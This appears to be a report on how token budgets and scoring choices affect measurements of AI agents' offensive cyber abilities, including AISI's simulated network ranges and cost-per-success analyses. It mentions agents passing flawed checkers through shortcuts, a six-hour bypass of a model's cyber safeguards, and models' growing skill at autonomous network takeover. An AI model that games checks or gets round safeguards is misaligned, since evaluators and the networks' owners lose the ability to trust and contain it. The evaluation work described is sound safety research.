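A false vulnerability report wastes developers' time, but an attacker who gets into a system through a shortcut loses nothing. The ceiling therefore matters more for judging how far to trust a benchmark score than for estimating what an attacker can achieve.

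Flaws in a checker can inflate scores much more when k is high. If an agent cannot solve a task but passes the check through a shortcut in 2% of attempts, its expected score on that task is 2% under pass@1 and 45% under pass@30. The same flaw can therefore be negligible in a system card that reports pass@1 and serious in one that reports pass@30.

An evaluator can get past the ceiling by examining all the accepted attempts instead of stopping at the first. In the example with 5% true successes and 2% shortcuts, fifty attempts produce three or four accepted results on average, with a 92% chance that at least one is real. Identifying the real ones requires a second checker, which may also be imperfect. For ExploitGym, Anthropic had each model under test judge whether its own captured flags came from the intended vulnerability. Anthropic checked this method against attempts that experts had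 reviewed, but a model may still be more likely to overlook its own mistakes than another model's.

Checkers can also reject correct answers. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 competitive programming problems through the official tests, and on 35 problems at least one correct solution failed. Stroebl and colleagues consider such errors less harmful, because an agent can keep trying until the checker accepts a correct answer. But if the checker rejects every correct answer to a task, the task will look impossible however many attempts the agent makes.

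Some checkers return different results for the same answer. Brown and colleagues found such tests in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, but removing these problems made little difference to their overall curve.

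## Larger token budgets for a single attempt

With a larger token budget, an agent can keep working on the same attempt instead of starting again. It runs a test, reads the error, revises its approach and tests again. Each round can provide information that a fresh attempt would lack, such as which inputs the target rejects, but the extra tokens help only if the agent uses that information.

McFadyen and colleagues count the tokens a model reads towards its budget, as well as the tokens it writes. The model rereads the history of the attempt at every step, so an agent that carries 100,000 tokens of history through 500 steps uses up a budget of 50 million tokens even if it writes very little. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so long attempts depend on compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the history with a summary.

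### How to read a cumulative success curve

A cumulative success curve shows the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time they have used a given number of tokens. Suppose there are N attempts, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens that attempt i has used when it first submits a correct answer. For pass-or-fail tasks, the definition McFadyen and colleagues use amounts to

S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

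Attempts that never succeed count only in N. The curve can level off but never fall, because a success stays a success.

An evaluator can draw the whole curve of success rate against token budget from one set of runs at the largest budget, by counting how many attempts had succeeded by each smaller limit. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, points out that the results are comparable to those of separate tests at each budget only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent that knows it has 2 million tokens may skip a slow method that it would try with 50 million.

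These curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the number of tokens by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means that every doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points. Each gain therefore takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before, even though the line can look like steady progress. If going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds five points, so does going from 32 to 64 million, which takes 32 million extra tokens instead of 1 million.

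If a model's success rate is still rising at the token limit, its final score is only a lower bound on what it could do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues checked this for ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and a limit of 50 million tokens. They counted the success rate as still rising if its slope between 25 and 50 million tokens was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models met this standard, but it is a low one, because two successes in that range out of a model's 355 attempts are enough to meet it.

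### The AISI and Irregular study

Most of the evidence on long attempts at cyber tasks comes from AISI. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before November 2025 and models released during that month on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar.

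Evaluators had previously seen little reason to pay for such long runs. Many older models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes or planned poorly. In the new tests, both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and kept gaining for longer. AISI concludes that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

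The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. If the set was about as large as the one McFadyen and colleagues analysed, that is around six tasks. An evaluator with a limit of 10 million tokens would have classified them as beyond the models' abilities.

In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. To show why this matters for safety decisions, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, the model would need around 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%.

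Individual runs were fairly cheap. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, though it was close to $100 on a few. The total cost adds up because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

AISI considers its samples large enough to show that budgets matter, but too small to measure success rates precisely, so the curves and the points where they flatten could shift with more data. It also cannot say exactly how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent. Models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used large budgets, which suggests that the model matters. The study covers only cyber tasks.

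McFadyen and colleagues report that, on the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models solved more of the hard tasks, succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve and used fewer output tokens to do so. But according to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Why the average rises so steadily

An equal gain per doubling of the token budget is a property of the average over many tasks. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that this pattern is easier to understand one task at a time. Successful attempts at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success on that task rises from low to high over a fairly narrow range of budgets. Other tasks have this rise at smaller or larger budgets, and the average over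 all tasks can be a smooth line.

The average also rises smoothly with repeated attempts, but the curve for a single task differs from the one for a longer single attempt. If an agent rarely solves a task, raising its chance of at least one success from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many independent attempts. Jorgensen and colleagues find that the change happens over a narrower range within one long attempt, so they treat serial and parallel scaling as distinct. This matters when an evaluator's budget is too small, because an agent given half as many attempts still has about half its chance of a rare success, while an agent given half the tokens it needs for one long attempt may have almost no chance.

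Returns from long attempts eventually shrink too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems outside cyber, including algorithm design and machine-learning research. The sessions at first improved faster than independent restarts would have, then slowed until each doubling of tokens added at most a constant amount to the score. These problems are scored on a continuous scale, so the result may not carry over to tasks where an agent either finds a flag or fails.

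Because long runs are expensive, evaluators would like to predict their results from short ones. A full evaluation of the kind that Jorgensen and colleagues studied takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a total of up to almost 27 billion tokens. They found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, which is a much weaker result than predicting a score at 50 million tokens. New models also solve tasks that older ones could not, and these successes are hard to predict from earlier results.

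### Cost per success

A success rate does not show whether success is affordable. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes also reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $10 each and three succeed, each success costs about $33. METR calls this measure "cost-of-pass". It is the average amount someone would spend if they made independent attempts until one worked.

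On one of Irregular's challenges, which involved a misused cryptographic method, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. The average run cost only $3.81, so each success cost about $224. On another challenge, the success rate was 4.16% and the average run cost $40.18, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved despite the low success rates.

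The actual cost of a success can differ widely from these averages because of luck. Someone who spends $224 on the first challenge has a 63% chance of success, and would need to spend about $670 for a 95% chance. The estimates are also uncertain when successes are rare. For example, one success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%, but one more success would double that rate and one fewer would reduce it to zero.

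Successful runs cost less than failed ones because the agent stops when it reaches the goal. On the second challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while many failed runs continued to the limit of 1,000 turns. The cost per success therefore depends on the limit, as an invented example shows. Out of 100 runs, 2 succeed after spending $2, another 18 after $5, 10 more after $10 and 2 more after $50. The other 68 never succeed.

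| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost of 100 runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $200 | $100 |
| $5 | 20 | $494 | $25 |
| $10 | 30 | $894 | $30 |
| $50 | 32 | $3,694 | $115 |

With a very low token limit, nearly every run ends before it can succeed, so the cost per success is high because it includes all the failed runs. A higher limit lets more runs finish, which lowers the cost per success. That cost rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs in which the agent made a fatal mistake early or faces a problem it cannot solve. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

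AISI suggests using the lowest point of the curve to choose a budget that reveals a model's capability without overspending. But that budget can still miss many successes. In the example it is $5, where the agent has 20 successes instead of 32. This budget is suitable for estimating what an attack would cost someone who can retry freely, but an evaluator needs a larger one to find out whether a model can solve a task at all.

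Irregular acknowledges that the measure, like pass@k, fits poorly when a failed attempt alerts the defenders or closes the way in. The measure also provides little information about challenges that no run has solved, unless the evaluator reports how much the runs cost, because a failure after $2 is much less informative than a failure after $10,000.

Dollar figures also go out of date and vary between models. At the prices in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model anyone can download. Tasks that both models always solved cost an average of $12.50 each with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek. Irregular recommends reporting token counts alongside cost.

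### Longer tasks need more tokens

In July 2026, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software engineering tasks from METR. In both groups, the relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if α = 1, and about five times as many if α = 0.7. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The rule fits the formula only loosely, since an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

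Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so an agent with a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. Failure on a long task may therefore reflect the budget rather than a lack of skill. However, the tasks vary widely around this trend, and the data include only tasks that some agent solved.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing two reasons for high token use. One is that longer tasks take more work, for agents as for people, and an agent's cost may stay a constant fraction of the human cost. The other is spending more on the same task to improve the result, which eventually brings smaller returns. When a larger budget raises a model's score on long tasks, part of the gain may come from giving the model enough tokens to finish.

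### Time horizons at different budgets

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 50% or 80%. Evaluators estimate the human time for each task, then fit a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR developed the method for software tasks. In June 2025, Peters (2025) applied it to five cyber benchmarks, giving each model one attempt per task, and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes and that the horizon doubled about every five months.

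AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses the stricter 80% threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes, which means AISI expects it to succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

All models in the May analysis had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI chose this low limit to make models comparable, and because without it the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and always solved the sixth without the limit.

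In its July analysis, AISI also estimated horizons at larger budgets. For each budget, it counted only the successes that came within that many tokens, then fitted the curve again. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, the horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

Twenty times as many tokens made the horizon six or seven times as long. If tokens were the only obstacle, the power law would predict a horizon at least 20 times as long. But the law describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success on 80% of attempts. Many failures must therefore have had causes other than the token budget.

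The 14-hour figure is the least certain. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate goes beyond the data. AISI also used a penalised fit, which can give a finite estimate even when a model succeeds on almost every task, but that estimate then depends partly on the penalty.

A study by Lyptus Research found a similar effect at the 50% success threshold. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget increased from 2 to 10 million tokens. That is about 3.4 times as long for five times the tokens, a slightly better return than in AISI's results. Horizons are comparable only if they use the same success threshold and token budget.

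### How the budget changes the measured pace of progress

A larger token budget also makes AI seem to improve faster. The extra tokens multiply newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models', which shortens the doubling time.

Suppose two models came out a year apart and, with a small budget, had horizons of 15 minutes and 2 hours. The horizon doubled three times in 12 months, or once every four months. If a larger budget raises the older model's horizon to 30 minutes and the newer one's to 14 hours, the horizon doubled 4.8 times in the same year, or once every two and a half months. The larger budget makes the trend 60% steeper.

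AISI found a difference of about this size. For models released in the year before its July analysis, the trend was around 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

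Even the slower of these trends is much faster than AISI's earlier estimates, which also used the 2.5-million-token limit. Those estimates put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate covered models since late 2024, but it predated the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were well above the trend. The choice of models and period can therefore affect the estimated doubling time as much as the token budget does.

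All these trends rest on few models and few long tasks. Leaving out any one model changed the February estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this check does not address the shortage of long tasks. Progress has continued since July. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer models solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

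A larger token budget does not always change how models compare. AISI found that on its narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, matched closed models released four months earlier. It still matched them when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used more tasks.

### Offensive and defensive tasks under a cost limit

Extra compute may help defenders less, depending on the task. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer tested models on Cybench and on Boss of the SOC, a set of 31 questions about two simulated intrusions. Agents answer these questions by searching security logs, and can also look up information elsewhere. The agents made three attempts at each task, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, and were not told their budgets.

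The researchers then went back through the finished runs and counted a success only if it had cost no more than $0.80. The table compares these results with the full runs:

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 | Cybench, full run | Defensive points, $0.80 | Defensive points, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

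The average gain was 10.6 percentage points on Cybench and 3.2 on the defensive questions, though GPT-5.5 gained more on defence. GPT-5.5 had already solved most Cybench challenges for less than $0.80, and Claude Opus 4.8 had already earned most of the defensive points, so part of the difference between offence and defence may come from how close each model was to the maximum score.

Kassianik and colleagues also ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on the defensive questions with a limit of $4.20. It scored 73.9%, compared with 73.0% at $2.10, a difference well within chance variation. But the run with the higher limit cost less in total, $39.29 instead of $43.50. The model hardly used the extra money, so this comparison is weak evidence about what more compute could achieve. A separate limit on the number of messages also cut short 14 of its 93 attempts.

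Memorised answers may also explain the flat defensive results, because the dataset dates from 2017. With no logs and no tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. If a model already knows an answer, a larger budget cannot help it much. The researchers' explanation is that defensive work depends more on choosing the right searches, and that a larger budget often goes to more searches after the agent has missed the important evidence. The results are consistent with both explanations.

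On Cybench, raising the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its total cost from $30.43 to $48.88 and added the equivalent of four solved challenges. Each additional success cost about 4.5 times as much as the average success under the lower limit.

The published costs per solved challenge are not directly comparable with Irregular's. They appear to be the total cost of all three attempts divided by the number of challenges solved in an average attempt, which makes them three times the cost per successful attempt. The published figure for GPT-5.5 is $1.16, but the model succeeded in about 110 of 117 attempts at a total cost of $42.47, or about $0.39 per success.

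### When refusals hide the effect of compute

Some strong models scored very low on Cybench because they refused most or all attempts. Claude Fable 5 refused every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 and succeeded in the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 39 attempts and succeeded in 77 of the other 78. These models may have refused the harder challenges more often, so their success rates on the attempts they did not refuse are not estimates of what they would score without refusals.

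A larger budget does not help an attempt that ends in a refusal, so a flat success curve may reflect a safeguard. Refusals also distort the cost per success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest published cost per solved challenge, $0.42, because its refusals cost almost nothing and every attempt it completed succeeded.

After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.2% on Cybench and Terra scored 85.5%. Fewer refusals probably explain a large part of the change, but the comparison was not controlled. The later runs were about two weeks after the first, and the service behind the models may have changed in the meantime. GPT-5.6 Luna's Cybench score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period, and all three models did worse on the defensive questions.

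## Attacks on simulated networks

An attack on an organisation's network usually takes many actions in a row, so a large token budget may matter more there than on a single puzzle. Evaluators study such attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. AISI built the three ranges that provide most of the public evidence: The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy.

### From one puzzle to a chain of steps

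The agent starts with some access to the network and an objective, such as taking control of a particular system. It has to learn what is on the network and break into a series of accounts and machines, using what it gains from each to reach the next. A CTF tests one or two of these skills in isolation. On a range, a later step may depend on something the agent found hours earlier, so it also has to keep track of what it has learned.

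The agent's changes to the network persist during an attempt. It can build on any access it gains to a machine, but a service it breaks may still be broken when the agent needs it later. The evaluator can rebuild the whole network before the next attempt, whereas an attacker on a real network can't expect the owner to do this.

When an attack requires many steps in sequence, a small chance of failure at each step can make the whole attack likely to fail. For example, an agent that completes each of 32 steps with a probability of 95% finishes the attack 19% of the time (0.95³²) if it gets one try per step. If it can retry each failed step once, it finishes 92% of the time. A larger token budget allows more retries, so it can greatly raise the success rate on a range where failed tries have no consequences.

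### Counting milestones

Most models would have scored zero on AISI's first two ranges if only complete attacks counted, so AISI also counts the steps an agent completes. An evaluator can record these steps without telling the agent, which then has to judge its own progress. In ExploitBench, the agent is told after each submission which steps it has passed.

Some steps take more work than others. The first study of these ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026), reports a best run of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. Those 22 steps (69%) correspond to only about 6 of the 14 hours that the researchers estimated an expert would need for the whole attack. AISI has since put the total at 20 hours. Step counts are also based on a planned route, so an agent that finds another route may skip some steps.

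Other evaluators score ranges differently. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has 15 internal ranges and counts each as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. On CyScenarioBench, a similar test by Irregular, the usual score is the share of runs that complete a scenario. By that measure, Claude Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports instead that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of the 11 scenarios (64%) at least once, which is not comparable with the other three scores.

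An agent's performance can look very different depending on the measure. An agent that completes a range in 30% of attempts would have a 99.7% chance of completing it at least once in 16 attempts. If its failed attempts usually got halfway, its average step count would be about 65% of the maximum.

### The first results on two ranges

Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks. The Last Ones is an attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover. Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

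On The Last Ones, newer models completed more steps with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. Folkerts and colleagues found that progress was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the budget, with no plateau.

The 59% is a relative increase in steps completed; there were no complete attacks. It fits the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens, around six more than with 10 million. That is slightly under two extra steps for each doubling of tokens. At this rate, the model would have needed several hundred times as many tokens to finish the attack, or more if the later steps are harder than the earlier ones.

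The finding of no plateau covers only the models given the larger budget. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* charts progress on The Last Ones but shows no runs beyond 10 million tokens for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.7, the two oldest models. Epoch AI judges that GPT-4o had stopped improving far below that limit. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes older models levelling off early and the newest ones improving steeply past 1 million tokens.

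Some of the curves are also based on few long runs. The chart averages 15 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 beyond that. If those five runs were better or worse than the rest, the average would shift at 10 million tokens for reasons unrelated to the budget. The curves for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview don't have this problem because each averages ten runs throughout.

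Models made much less progress on Cooling Tower. The most recent models in the study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and no run completed more than 3.

### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. Across all ten attempts, it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, as many as the best single run in the earlier study. The seven unsuccessful attempts must therefore have averaged about 18.

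The same model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTFs, so skill at single tasks did not ensure success on a whole network. Its performance on the range was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that limit.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems that an attacker has to pass through to reach the industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 had the same difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Neither model got far enough to be tested on the industrial equipment, so these failures are little evidence of how well either could attack it.

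AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Epoch AI explains that the first tests used an early internal version, while the newer one was the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. People who compared Mythos Preview with other models were therefore sometimes discussing different versions of it.

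With ten attempts per version, chance could explain some of the difference. If both versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as the observed one, three successes versus six, would occur in more than a third of such comparisons. For Cooling Tower, where the early version had no successes, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur in about a fifth. The newer version is probably stronger, since it did better on both ranges and on other benchmarks, but these runs are not enough to determine by how much.

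GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs in AISI's first report, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's May analysis reported 3 of 10. A difference of one run is too small to indicate any change in ability.

### Zero Energy

AISI planted weaknesses in the first two ranges that formed a route to the objective. Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, has no planted route. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit an attack path on its own in a network whose design had been through a security review.

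The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the range's protections, including separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software on the machines.

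The agents received only an objective, to gain administrative control of the research area's Windows systems. They proved success by recovering a secret belonging to the area's main administrator account. This check works much like a flag, and the evaluator does not need to know the route in advance. But with no prescribed steps, partial progress is harder to score, and a failed attempt alone does not show how close the agent came.

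AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The table brings together the number of complete attacks on the three ranges:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
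|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (May analysis) | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions. If the true success rate were below 78%, all twelve runs would succeed less than 5% of the time.

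The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. There is no human attack time to compare these with. Some coverage compared the fastest run with the five months AISI spent building the range, but building a network is a different task from attacking it.

AISI also reports that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. This may be partly because those ranges had a planted route, so agents had less need for original research.

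### How much came from budget and how much from newer models

AISI's results on the simulated network The Last Ones partly separate the effect of the model from that of the token budget, because AISI ran several models at more than one budget. GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 with 100 million, a difference of roughly 14 steps. Changing the model first, at 10 million tokens, adds 8 steps, and then raising the budget to 100 million adds another 6.

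Counting the larger budget first gives a different answer. GPT-4o's performance had already levelled off, so ten times as many tokens would probably have added almost nothing, and the newer model would account for nearly all of the 14 steps. Both calculations are valid. They differ because extra tokens helped the newer model much more than they would have helped GPT-4o, so the total can't be split neatly between budget and model.

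Later gains on the same range came from newer models with the same token limit. With 100 million tokens, the early version of Mythos Preview averaged about six more steps than Claude Opus 4.6. That gain was about as large as the one Claude Opus 4.6 got from a tenfold increase in its token limit. The early version of Mythos Preview also completed the attack, which no earlier model had done at any limit tested.

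Even this comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the model, because runs with the same limit can use different amounts of compute. Models differ in size and price per token, and some runs may stop before they reach the limit.

Zero Energy provides less information about the effect of larger budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that it was less capable than the Astra models under the test conditions, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

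Both Astra models succeeded in every run, but they differed in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model took 36% as long and cost 39% as much. These ratios also depend on server speeds and prices, so token counts would be a better comparison.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 100% of its runs, but at least half of them used 73.1 million tokens or more. A limit of 50 million tokens, as in AISI's longer CTF tests, would have cut the measured success rate to 50% or less, and an evaluator might have concluded that the model was unreliable.

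It is also unclear how much harder Zero Energy is than the older ranges. AISI describes stronger controls but cannot quantify the difference, and no model in the table has results on both Zero Energy and an older range. Running the newer version of Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, or GPT-6 Astra on Cooling Tower, would give one model results on both. An evaluator could then separate the effect of budget from that of the model by running each model with the same agent software to a common high limit and publishing the full success curve.

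### The gap between ranges and defended networks

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower simulate small, weakly defended networks. Nobody watches for intruders, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm on a real network. It can therefore use its whole budget on trial and error.

The earlier example of a 32-step attack shows how much detection could matter. With one retry for each failed step, the agent succeeded 92% of the time. If defenders notice half of all failed tries and shut the attacker out, the success rate falls to 43%, and unlimited retries would raise it only to 44%. Using extra compute for retries therefore helps little when a mistake can end the attack. The compute could still help an agent plan more carefully or rehearse on a copy of the network.

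Irregular's tests suggest that models' ability to avoid detection has improved more slowly than their other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on evasion, but it scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from Sol's 85%. The exercises are short, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model could stay hidden during a long attack.

Zero Energy closes part of the gap, with security software that can block some actions automatically and a network that follows many standard defensive practices. But it has no security team or AI system to investigate alerts and respond. The result therefore does not show whether the Astra models could have gone unnoticed for 15 hours or kept their access after someone reacted.

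Several other conditions made the range easier than AISI intended or easier than some real networks:

- A configuration error let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside. They had no login credentials, but their position was close to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.
- AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation.
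- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Some differences from real networks could make the simulation either easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy is small and has no real users, cloud services or forgotten old systems, which many organisations have. A larger network offers more ways in but takes longer to explore. The agents also had no internet access or human guidance, both of which a real attacker could have. AISI therefore calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, although that applies to their general ability and not to every defended network.

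In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. This is consistent with the result on Zero Energy, because Irregular used different targets, and some of Zero Energy's protections were missing or easy to bypass.

AISI tested all three models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what an ordinary user can do with them. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk security help and requires extra vetting for broader access. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, and AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating.

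Tests without safeguards remain relevant because safeguards can fail. When AISI evaluated GPT-5.5, it took six hours to develop a method that bypassed the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to The Decoder.

According to Thesis9, AISI plans to start agents outside the network in some tests of the next version of Zero Energy and inside it in others. Comparing the results would show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in. Results so far can't show this, because the agents on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also began with access to the network.

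## Searching real software for unknown vulnerabilities

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in a real program, so a search for new ones has no success rate, unlike a benchmark with a fixed number of tasks. Researchers can only count the confirmed findings and compare that number with the runs, money or hours of human review needed to produce them.

### Findings without a denominator

Suppose a program has N flaws, and each run has a probability pᵢ of finding flaw i. The expected number of different flaws found in k independent runs is

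D(k) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

where the sum covers all N flaws. Dividing D(k) by N would give coverage, as on a benchmark, but N is unknown. If a search finds nothing, the program may have few flaws or the agent may be bad at finding them. It is also hard to compare searches of different programs, because ten findings in a neglected project may take less skill than one in a program that experts have examined for decades.

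Searching for unknown flaws has an advantage over a benchmark because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. But it can be hard to tell whether a flaw was unknown. The security company VulnCheck found several cases in which a project seems to have released a fix before Anthropic reported the flaw. These cases do not show that the model copied anything, because a finding may wait a long time for review before anyone reports it.

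### From candidate to repair

In most large searches, an agent first produces candidate findings, which range from reproducible crashes to suspicions about a piece of code. A checker such as a sanitizer then confirms them automatically where possible. The searchers also remove duplicates, since many runs can find the same flaw and one flaw can cause several different crashes.

Next, a person reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and checks whether a patch already exists. The searchers report confirmed flaws privately to the software's maintainers, who write and release a patch. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the usual convention is to publish the details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

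Extra inference compute mainly produces more candidate vulnerabilities. The automatic check and the people who do the remaining work determine how many of these lead to fixes.

### One hundred runs without a checker

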